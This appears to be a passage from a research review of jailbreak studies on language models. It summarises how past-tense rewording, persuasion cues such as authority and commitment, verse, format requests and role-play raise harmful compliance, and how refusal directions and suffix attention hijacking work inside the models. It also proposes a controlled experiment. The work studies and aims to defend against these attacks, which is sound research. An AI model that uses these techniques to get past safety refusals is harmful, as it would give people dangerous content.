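Changing what a request asks for can greatly affect whether a model complies. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code, and had a model rewrite each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model being tested then complied on all four tries in 263 cases, compared with about 29 expected if rewriting made no difference. The requests were benign or merely controversial, and the experiment had no control that reworded them while still asking for the same thing. Even so, a rewording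 that asks for less could easily be mistaken for a jailbreak, when the model may have been right to answer the milder request.

Experimenters can guard against this by checking each pair before they see the model's answers:

- To check meaning, they can ask people or a separate model whether a full answer to one version would also satisfy the other.
- To check length, they can count tokens in both versions.
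- To check fluency, they can measure how predictable each version is to a separate language model. A garbled prompt may get fewer refusals only because the model did not understand it.

*Before Retrieval Begins* includes automated checks of clause length and whether each part is present. Only 147 of its 296 requests had three separable parts, so the results may not apply to requests that are harder to split into parts.

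### Changing the tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested whether models answer harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests, and a request counted as a success if any of its rewordings got a harmful answer. On GPT-4o, the success rate rose from 1% for the direct requests to 88% for the reworded ones, according to a GPT-4 judge. According to a Llama 3 judge, the rate for the reworded requests was 65%.

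Repeated attempts explain part of that rise, but they could not explain most of it. With a single rewording per request, the success rate was 57%, which is the fairer figure to compare with 1%. If direct requests succeed 1% of the time, trying each one 20 times would succeed on at most about 18% of them, assuming the tries are independent.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also had the same model rewrite requests in the future tense, again with 20 attempts per request. This controls for retries and for the effect of rewording a request as a question. The future tense succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o and 5% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 88% and 53% for the past tense. Much of the effect on GPT-4o therefore does not depend on the past tense. The remaining difference may not be purely grammatical, because a general account can answer a question about history, while a question about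 the future requires a plan.

The experiment did not hold length or complexity fixed, but the rewordings are short, ordinary questions, so neither is likely to have increased much. The most likely explanation is a gap in the training data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave GPT-3.5 Turbo extra training on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 requests, then tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the extra training data, the attack's success rate was 0%, compared with 74% for the original model. The model also refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%.

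These models are old, and there appears to be no comparable test of tense on current ones. The reasoning models of late 2024 were still vulnerable, with a 78% success rate on o1-preview after 20 attempts, although many answers were less specific. OpenAI had put an input filter in front of the o1 models. It blocked 78% of direct requests and 27% of past-tense ones on average, so part of the effect on those models came from evading the filter.

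### Persuasion with matched controls

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven principles of persuasion from social psychology on GPT-4o mini. Each prompt asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each principle and request, the researchers wrote one persuasive prompt and one control of similar length, tone and context. They ran each prompt 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations. On average, the model complied in 33.3% of conversations with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive prompts.

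| Principle | Insult, control | Insult, persuasion | Drug, control | Drug, persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 31.9% | 72.4% | 4.7% | 95.2% |
| Commitment | 18.8% | 100.0% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| Liking | 28.3% | 49.6% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | 12.2% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| Scarcity | 13.2% | 85.1% | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Social proof | 90.4% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 17.5% |
| Unity | 2.1% | 46.5% | 29.6% | 54.2% |

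The authority prompts are the clearest case of a large effect at nearly constant length and complexity. The persuasive version and the control differ only in whether they say a famous AI developer or an unknown person with no knowledge of AI vouched for the request. Compliance with the drug request was 4.7% in the control and 95.2% in the persuasive version. Part of that gap could come from the control, since saying that the person knows nothing about AI may itself reduce compliance.

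The seven control prompts for the drug request all lack the persuasive element, but compliance ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% depending on the rest of the wording. So one control prompt per principle is too few to represent "the same request without persuasion".

The 28,000 conversations are also much weaker evidence than they seem, because they test only 14 pairs of texts. If each conversation counts as an independent observation, the average effect of 39 percentage points has a margin of error of about 1 point. If each pair counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19 to 58 points. Persuasion still has a clear effect, but its size in new prompts is very uncertain. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect fell to 28 points.

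Every conversation counted separately, so the number of attempts was the same throughout. Conversation length differed for commitment, the principle with the largest effect. Its persuasive version added a turn to first get the model to comply with a milder request, while the control asked directly. Without the two commitment pairs, the average effect falls from 39 points to 30.

A larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, in 126,000 conversations covering six regulated substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%, and the effect was positive for every principle on every model. Commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, and it again added a turn to the conversation. The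 other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average.

The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to. This makes the test sensitive because a change to the prompt can raise or lower the refusal rate, but the average effect would probably be smaller on requests that models nearly always refuse.

### Recasting requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) had a model turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse, following one fixed set of instructions. They sent the prose and verse versions once each to 25 models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for prose to 43.07% for verse. Twenty handwritten poems had a higher rate, 62%, but they contained different requests.

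The effect varied widely between models. Unsafe answers rose from 8.8% to 76.7% on one DeepSeek model and from 1.1% to 6.1% on GPT-5, and fell from 2.3% to 0.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may sometimes fail to understand the request in a poem. Differences in safety training could also explain much of the variation, since the results differed more between providers than between model sizes.

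Each prompt was tried only once, so retries cannot explain the rise. The experiment did not control length or complexity, so both could contribute. Turning prose into verse also adds metaphor, rhythm, unusual words and often a small story. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these features, but they also conclude that surface form alone is enough to defeat refusal. That conclusion holds only if the verse and prose versions are the same request. They checked that each poem stayed in the same category of harm and discarded fewer than 1%, but two requests in one category can require very different amounts of detail.

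The judges may have added to the difference between prose and verse. Three language models voted on each answer, with instructions to count willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even if the answer contained no useful information. People checked a sample of 600 answers and agreed well with the judges overall, but separate error rates for prose and verse would be more informative.

A simple way to find which feature of verse makes a jailbreak work would be to write the same request in plain prose, metaphorical prose, plain rhyming lines, and full verse, all at the same length.

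### Changing format and tone

*When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing complexity. Many harmful requests in standard test sets contain a phrase about the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o remove these phrases from 2,134 requests, leaving only the harmful content. They used a separate model to check that each full request implied its shortened version, and inspected 100 pairs by hand. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often to the full requests.

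Removing longer or more complex phrases tended to have a larger effect, with complexity measured as the change in a readability score. Both correlations were very weak, at 0.129 for length and 0.078 for complexity, so length accounts for less than 2% of the variation in effect between requests and complexity for less than 1%. Because the phrases were short and their length and complexity were not randomized, these results provide little evidence about attacks that add hundreds of intricate words.

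Removing a phrase can also change the request. One original prompt asked for detailed instructions that avoided specialised tools, and the shortened version dropped both requirements. A model may give a less harmful answer to a bare phrase because the phrase doesn't make clear what the user wants.

In a smaller test, Xiao and colleagues added six fixed styles to 50 harmful requests. Asking for a list raised the attack success rate by 1.5 percentage points on average, asking for a poem by 10.2, and asking for a news article by 13.4. Each of these formats takes only a few words to name, so length is unlikely to explain the differences.

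The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training on 1,000 harmless instructions, many of them phrased as requests for lists or poems. The model became more vulnerable to harmful requests in whichever style it had been trained on, and more so when that style made up a larger share of the data. In the OLMo models, whose training data is public, phrases that helped harmful requests succeed were more common in the instruction data than phrases that did not. These results suggest that familiar wording, and not just strange text, can get harmful requests past refusal, perhaps because the model has learned to associate that wording with harmless requests.

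The effect of tone is less certain. *Say It Differently* (Panda and Rai, 2025) rewrote harmful requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, curious and polite, and tested them on 16 models. On one set of 200 requests, the average success rate was about 10% for the originals and 36% for free-form rewrites. But no single tone succeeded more than 14% of the time, so the 36% apparently includes every request for which at least one of the eleven versions worked. Having eleven tries instead of one could explain much of the increase. The study also did not hold length or complexity fixed.

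### What simple changes show about complexity

The tense and authority results show that an attack does not need to be complex. Rewording requests as short questions in a different tense got harmful answers to 57% of them on the first try, and changing who vouched for the request changed compliance by 90 percentage points.

Neither result rules out an effect of complexity. Adding intricate instructions to the past-tense questions might have raised or lowered their 57% success rate, but nobody tested this. The commitment prompts already succeeded every time, so added complexity could not have raised their success rate. Complexity might also matter more on newer models if developers have trained them to refuse the simple rewordings.

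Some evidence suggests that complexity alone does not make an attack succeed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested optimised strings, which are very hard to predict, on the same 100 requests. As judged by Llama 3, the strings succeeded on 1% of requests to GPT-4o, compared with 65% for the past tense. But other researchers had built the strings to attack a different model, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to resist them.

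Studies that mention complexity often measure something else. Zhu and colleagues, for example, used the number of tokens a jailbreak adds as a stand-in for its complexity. Pan and colleagues' rewriting experiment came closer to measuring complexity itself, but it probably changed several features at once.

### A design that would separate them

An experiment could vary complexity, length and the number of attempts independently. Researchers would write 40 templates, each based on a different idea, and produce six versions of each: a simple and a complex one at 100, 400 and 1,600 tokens. For each template, they would draw 25 harmful requests at random from a pool of 100 and insert them into all six versions. Trying each of the resulting 6,000 prompts 20 separate times would produce 120,000 answers per model, about as many as Meincke and colleagues collected in 2026.

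An experiment could measure complexity as the average unpredictability of the template's tokens, as estimated by a separate language model. If length is fixed, average and total unpredictability rise together, which avoids the disagreement between the two large studies of conversations. The simple and complex versions would have to give the same instructions in the same order. The number of instructions is another kind of complexity and would need to be varied separately.

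For the chance p that a single attempt succeeds, the analysis could use

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂ log L + β₃C log L + u + v + wC.

C is 0 for a simple version and 1 for a complex one, and L is the length divided by 400 tokens. β₁ is the effect of complexity at 400 tokens, and β₃ measures how that effect changes with length. The random effects u and v allow some requests and some templates to succeed more often than others, and w lets the effect of complexity differ between templates. The model treats requests and templates as samples from larger populations, so the uncertainty applies to new ones as well as to those in the experiment.

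The 20 attempts would show how many requests succeed at least once within one, five or 20 tries. Complexity could raise the share that succeed in one try but lower the share that succeed within 20, if it made easy requests easier and hard ones harder. The wording would stay the same between attempts, so the attacker could not learn from refusals.

The researchers would also insert harmless requests into the same templates. If the model answered those less well in the complex versions, some of its apparent refusals or failures on harmful requests could come from misunderstanding the prompt. People would label a sample of answers from each of the six versions to check whether the judge made more mistakes on some versions than on others. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment on several models, since the same change can have opposite effects on different models. In Jordan's test,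 an earlier refusal of a more extreme request raised compliance by 36.5 points on Claude Opus 5 and lowered it by 23 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The precision would depend more on the number of templates than on the number of answers. In the 2025 persuasion experiment, the effect had a standard deviation of about 34 points across the 14 pairs of prompts. If the effect of complexity varied as much between templates, 40 templates would give a margin of error of about 11 points, and reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 180 templates. The effect of a single kind of change may vary less than the effects of seven different principles of persuasion did. Researchers could measure this variation in a pilot with a few templates before writing the rest.

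## How attacks suppress refusal inside the model

Experiments on prompts can show that a change of wording makes a model give harmful answers more often, but not how. With an open-weight model, researchers can also measure and edit the numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt. They have found an internal signal that strongly affects refusal, and several very different kinds of prompt weaken this signal.

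### Finding a refusal direction

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, so the difference between two lists has a direction and a length.

The main method comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that separates one speaker from the other, so they are the same for every prompt. The researchers then subtracted one average from the other:

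r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions).

Each combination of layer and template token gives a different r. They tested these on another 32 instructions of each kind to find the r that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little other change in behaviour.

Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The strength of the signal in an activation x is the dot product r̂·x, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Removing the direction means subtracting that part of x:

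x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂.

Suppose each token had only two numbers, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 10). The signal is then 3 + 8 = 11, and removing it leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose signal is zero. Arditi and colleagues removed the signal at every layer and every token. To add the direction, they replaced x with x + r at a single layer.

### Reading the signal and changing it

Harmful and harmless instructions differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in whether the model refuses them, and the direction r could reflect any of these differences. A strong signal along r on refused requests would therefore not show that the signal causes refusal. Removing r is an intervention that tests for causation, because it changes only the activations and keeps the prompt the same.

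Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without any edit, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction greatly reduced refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The method also works on Qwen3-14B, the reasoning model that Zhao and colleagues examined. Adding the direction cut that model's compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

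An edit could also stop refusals by damaging the model so badly that it can no longer write sensible ones. Arditi and colleagues checked for such damage with standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed the scores by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

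The direction only partly controls whether a model gives harmful answers. With it removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 requests without a system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. The direction is also not unique. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several directions that each increase refusal when added, including refusal of benign requests. Their effects are similar but not identical. Arditi and colleagues caution that their direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger".

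### A random suffix as a placebo

Arditi and colleagues then studied how an attack affects this signal in the small model Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took one optimised suffix (a string added to the end of a request) and 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refuses. They ran each instruction alone, with the optimised suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They used 128 harmless instructions as a baseline.

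The signal was strong for the plain harmful instructions and stayed strong with the random suffixes. With the optimised suffix it fell to about the level of the harmless instructions.

The random suffix controls for the effect of adding text. It has the same length and position as the optimised suffix, so neither length nor position can explain the difference between their effects. It is also a rough control for complexity, although Arditi and colleagues did not present it as one. Random text is about as hard to predict as text can be, so it should be at least as complex as the optimised suffix by measures based on predictability, yet it hardly affected the refusal signal.

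They also examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. These heads normally attend to the harmful instruction, but when the optimised suffix was added, they attended more to it and contributed much less to the refusal direction.

This evidence comes from one suffix on one small model, a limit that Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. The suffix was also already known to work, and they measured the signal at the last token before the answer. Any prompt that is about to get a harmful answer might show a weak signal there, whatever the cause. To show that the suffix works by weakening the signal, they would need to restore the signal with the suffix still in the prompt and see whether the model refused again.

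### Blocking and restoring the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, came closer to such a test. They built 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, using one search program with the same settings throughout, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. All the suffixes were unintelligible strings, but many worked on only a few per cent of the instructions, while the best worked on 20% to 60%.

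The researchers sampled 1,000 successful attacks and stopped the model from passing information directly from the suffix to the template tokens before the answer. Nearly all of the attacks then failed. Blocking the suffix's direct influence on other parts of the text caused only occasional failures. The first block still defeated most attacks when the researchers wrote the agreeable opening into the answer themselves, so the suffix does more than supply an agreeable first word.

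They also ran the test in reverse. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same instruction, then copied the attention heads' outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded, even though their text had not changed. The template tokens therefore mediate the effect of these suffixes, because blocking the path to them removes most of the effect and supplying the information directly restores most of it.

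To measure how far a suffix takes over the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. If Y is everything the attention heads write at the last template token, and Yₛ is the part that comes from the suffix, then

dominance = (Yₛ·Y) / (Y·Y).

The scores for all parts of the text add up to 1. The researchers compared optimised suffixes with random text, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, a demand for a particular harmless opening, and a handwritten jailbreak. The optimised suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as the others, including the handwritten jailbreak, so strong hijacking may be specific to optimised strings.

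Among 350 suffixes, those with higher dominance worked on more instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the layer where the link was strongest. The pattern held when the team measured dominance only in attempts that the model refused, so dominance is not just a by-product of the model having started to comply, which was a possible reading of Arditi's result.

Weakening the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens also made the models harder to jailbreak. The researchers reduced the strongest 1% of these links to a tenth of their strength. On a set of attacks chosen to succeed about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most 2.2 points.

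The hijacking plausibly weakens activity along the refusal direction, since a model that receives little information from the harmful instruction is less likely to produce a refusal signal. This is an inference, because Ben-Tov and colleagues did not establish how the two are related.

### Which suffixes work on new requests

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured the refusal direction across far more attacks. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not built for. This gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs for each of four models.

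If a is the activation for the request alone, b the activation with the suffix, and v the refusal direction, they measured three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity, a·v, is how strongly the request triggers the signal by itself.
- Suffix push, a·v − b·v, is how far the suffix lowers the signal.
- Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions, at right angles to v.

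They then fitted a logistic regression with all three, allowing for the fact that some requests and some suffixes succeed more often than others. Each figure below is the change in the log-odds of success when a feature rises by one standard deviation:

| Feature | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
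| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

All of these are statistically significant except refusal connectivity on Llama 3.2. Push had the largest effect on every model but Vicuna. Increasing push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 37 on Llama 2, with the other features at their averages.

The first two rows may describe a single fact. The signal that remains after the suffix is added equals connectivity minus push. If success depends only on that remaining signal, it should rise with push and, for the same push, fall with connectivity. The estimates for all four models have those signs, but connectivity by itself had a significant effect only on Vicuna.

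The last row, orthogonal shift, is harder to interpret. When Ball and colleagues tested it alone, larger shifts were associated with more successful attacks on all four models, but the effect turned negative on two of them when push was added to the regression. Suffixes that disturb the activations a lot probably do so in many directions at once, so the estimate for either measure depends on whether the regression includes the other.

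Similarity in meaning between a request and the one a suffix was built for accounted for less than 5% of the variation in success on every model. The three internal measures and their interactions accounted for between 19% and 69%.

Ball and colleagues also tried two interventions, with weaker results. In the first, they had a model reword each request ten times. Versions with a stronger refusal signal were harder to attack, but the correlations were only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so the signal accounted for at most about 3% of the variation. Some versions also added a hypothetical frame, which could affect refusal by itself.

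In the second intervention, the researchers changed the search program to favour suffixes with more push. On 20 requests to Llama 3.2, the success rate was 1.38% with the original program and 2.14% with the best of six settings, but it fell below 1% when the program favoured push more strongly. Favouring orthogonal shift raised the number of successes in 2,000 attempts from 29 to 53 at the best setting and lowered it to 2 at the worst. The researchers chose the best settings after seeing the results, so these gains only modestly support a causal effect. The much larger effects in the regression are associations, though the edits by Arditi and colleagues make a causal interpretation more plausible.

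### Simple wording that weakens the signal

If attacks succeed by weakening the refusal signal, simple prompts should be able to weaken it too. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about hazardous knowledge. The model often refused some of the questions when they were open-ended, but almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

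The researchers measured the signal as a cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For questions that the model usually refused when they were open-ended, the similarity was between 0.11 and 0.12. For the same questions in multiple-choice form, it was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless text. Most of the drop in refusal came from the instruction to reply with only a letter, which cut the probability of a refusal's usual first word from about 0.5 to 0.05 in all three wordings. Describing the task as multiple choice without asking for a single letter left much of the refusal in place.

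Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the ten attention heads that did most to favour the answer letters. The probability of the refusal word rose only slightly, from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. On Qwen3-8B, refusal did not return, and the difference in the signal was much weaker. A single letter also reveals less than a written explanation, so the model may comply partly because the request is milder.

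In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) made an even smaller change, turning harmful statements into questions and then adding a "Yes" that restored the original claim. On Qwen3.5-VL-27B, the question form lowered the refusal signal in 99 of 105 samples, and the "Yes" recovered only 63% of the loss on average. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions.

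Their next experiment comes closest of any in these studies to a full test of mediation. They took 13 cases in which the model refused the statement but neither of the other versions. They kept the affirmed question as the prompt but replaced its activations at one layer with those from the statement, and the model refused in 12 cases. When they restored only the part of the difference that matched the original change from statement to question, the model refused in 11. When they first removed the refusal direction from that part at the last two tokens, it refused in only 1. Random changes of the same size did not restore refusal in any case.

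There are only 13 of these cases, and Xu and colleagues selected them because the model's behaviour had changed. In these cases, there is strong evidence that the wording affected refusal largely through the internal signal. The rewording added almost no length or complexity.

### Role-play and other attacks

Ordinary jailbreaks are longer and combine several features. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) split role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions, and tested all eight combinations on four models. Adding the scenario raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points when the closing instructions were present, and adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. These figures include any effect of the extra text, because the study didn't use filler text of equal length as a control.

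The researchers also matched each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and compared the model's activations for the two. In three models, when role-play succeeded, 75% to 80% of the usual difference remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained where the answer begins. When the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained at that point. The models apparently still represented the harmful content, but it had less influence on the answer.

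Chowdhury and colleagues then kept the role-play prompt and shifted the activations towards their average without the scenario. Compliance with harmful requests fell by between 13 and 72 points, depending on the model. But the same edit also raised refusal of harmless requests, by 33.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and 87.4 on Gemma 2 9B, so it does not show that the scenario worked by changing that particular signal. They conclude that these internal states influence refusal, but not that the fading difference mediates the effect of role-play.

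*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found that signals along five refusal directions in Llama 3 8B also fell by 10% to 58% under other prompt-based jailbreaks. *Furina* (2026) found that suppressing the refusal direction in Llama 2 7B made attacks near the boundary of refusal more successful, but made essentially no difference to requests whose meaning had been disguised by rewriting. This suggests that some attacks do not depend on the refusal signal, so different attacks may defeat refusal in different ways.

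### Linking complexity to the signal

The evidence on mediation suggests that even a simple-looking feature of a prompt can matter by weakening the refusal signal. Turning a statement into a question weakens the signal, while random strings, which are highly complex, barely affect it. Complexity, meaning unpredictable text, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to suppress the signal.

It could still contribute. For example, intricate instructions might draw attention away from a harmful request more than simple ones of the same length, but none of these studies tested that.

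An experiment that varies complexity at a fixed length could do so if the researchers also measured the signal at the template tokens. If the complex prompts lowered the signal, they would run those prompts again with the signal set to its value in the matching simple version. The part of complexity's effect that passes through the signal is then

P(comply | complex prompt) − P(comply | complex prompt, signal from simple prompt).

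Suppose a model complies with 10% of the simple prompts and 40% of the complex ones, so complexity raises compliance by 30 percentage points. If restoring the signal lowers compliance with the complex prompts to 15%, complexity would account for 25 of those points through its effect on the signal. If compliance stayed at 40%, complexity would be working in some other way.

Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions would show whether any disturbance has this effect. Testing harmless requests in the same complex prompts would show whether the edit restores the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones or just makes it refuse more.

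## Whether different attacks break refusal in the same way

Several very different prompts weaken the refusal signal, but they may do it for different reasons. One attack might hide the harm in a request, while another leaves the harm obvious but blocks the refusal. Researchers disagree about whether most attacks share a mechanism, which affects whether a single property, such as complexity, could explain why they all succeed.

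### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested whether the internal effect of one class of jailbreak could help block other classes. They ran 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests to four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked well, they computed a jailbreak vector:

v = average of (activation with the jailbreak − activation without it).

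They took the activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. They then reran jailbreaks that had succeeded, subtracting one of the vectors at every token.

Subtracting a jailbreak vector cut the average success rate from 100% to 14% or less, whichever type of jailbreak the vector came from. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left the rate between 57% and 71%. Even the vector from optimised strings stopped every jailbreak in the test on the three models where it was available. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests made the models comply with 27% to 93% of the requests, compared with at most 19% for a random vector.

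The attacks therefore have something in common, but it may only be that they all get the model to comply. These models mostly refuse the plain requests and comply with the jailbroken ones, so every jailbreak vector contains some of the difference between being about to refuse and being about to comply. Subtracting any of these vectors pushes the model towards refusal, which could stop an attack regardless of how it works.

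Ball and colleagues also looked for a more specific common cause by computing a harm direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them. Effective jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most of the models, but a larger drop did not mean a more successful attack. A jailbreak that hid the request among poetry-writing tasks lowered the signal more than most others, yet it succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. An evil-persona prompt caused a smaller drop on Qwen 14B but succeeded on 97% of requests.

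The results also depend on where harm is measured. Ball and colleagues measured it at the tag that ends the user's instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found a refusal signal. When they instead used a harm direction averaged over all the tokens, the drops in perceived harm were smaller on every model except MPT 7B. Some of the apparent loss of harm perception may therefore have been a loss of the refusal signal.

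### Evidence for separate mechanisms

The main evidence on the other side comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts something about the prompt or the model's behaviour. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

A non-linear probe can also represent cases in which the effect of one activation depends on the others.

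In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, for a dataset of 10,800 attempts. They trained probes on five open-weight models to predict an attack's success from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new examples of attack methods seen in training, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

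Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing. The exception was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, where the probes transferred better. They concluded that different attacks exploit different features of a prompt.

A probe could also fail on a new attack even if that attack works by the same mechanism as the ones it was trained on. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median attack method succeeded 4% of the time and the best one 40%. A probe can therefore do well by learning to recognise the methods that succeed most often, but this doesn't help with an unfamiliar method. Pan and colleagues' classifier had a similar weakness with repeated templates. Training probes on equal numbers of successes and failures from each method would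 remove this shortcut.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to edit activations. With a linear probe, they moved every activation along the same direction, w. With a non-linear probe, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction changed, so the edit depended on the original activations. The non-linear edits changed compliance more, both up and down, and the strongest nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. They chose edits that hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test, so damage to the model is unlikely to explain these changes.

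This suggests that a single linear direction misses some of what makes jailbreaks succeed. It does not show that each attack has its own mechanism, and Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have missed universal features. The two sets of results are compatible if attacks start differently but end in the same loss of refusal. Ball's edits could then act on the shared last step, while Kirch's probes detect traces of the earlier steps that differ.

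### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request because its activations lack a signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the signal is present but does not lead to a refusal. A request hidden in computer code might cause the first kind of failure, and a persona that is supposed to ignore all rules might cause the second.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found the signals for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so harmful requests that it accepted had activations similar to those of other accepted requests. They report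 a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the two directions represent different things. The researchers therefore asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the answer. For a harmless request, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harm direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

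A reader on LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. They also found that harm directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did. An attack that hides one kind of harm may therefore fail to hide another.

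Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a detector that reads the harm signal directly. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built to flag unsafe text.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found a different pattern for each:

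| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Strong | Weak |
| Rewriting by an attacker model | Weak | Strong |
| Request hidden in code | Weak | Weak |

The persona attack fits what Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, since the harm signal is present but another instruction prevails. The code attack fits mismatched generalization, because the disguised request triggers neither the harm signal nor the refusal signal. The rewriting attack is harder to explain, because a strong refusal signal should have led to a refusal. The rewritten requests may also have been milder than the originals, in which case a weaker harm signal would be partly correct.

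These patterns come from a late layer. Around the middle of the model, the harm and refusal directions are nearly the same, so a researcher measuring there could easily see only one mechanism, even though two are visible at a later layer. Ball and colleagues took their vectors from middle layers, but in different models.

The harm signal can also return after the model has started to answer. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers and found strong harm and refusal signals for the persona and rewriting attacks, and moderate ones for the code attack.

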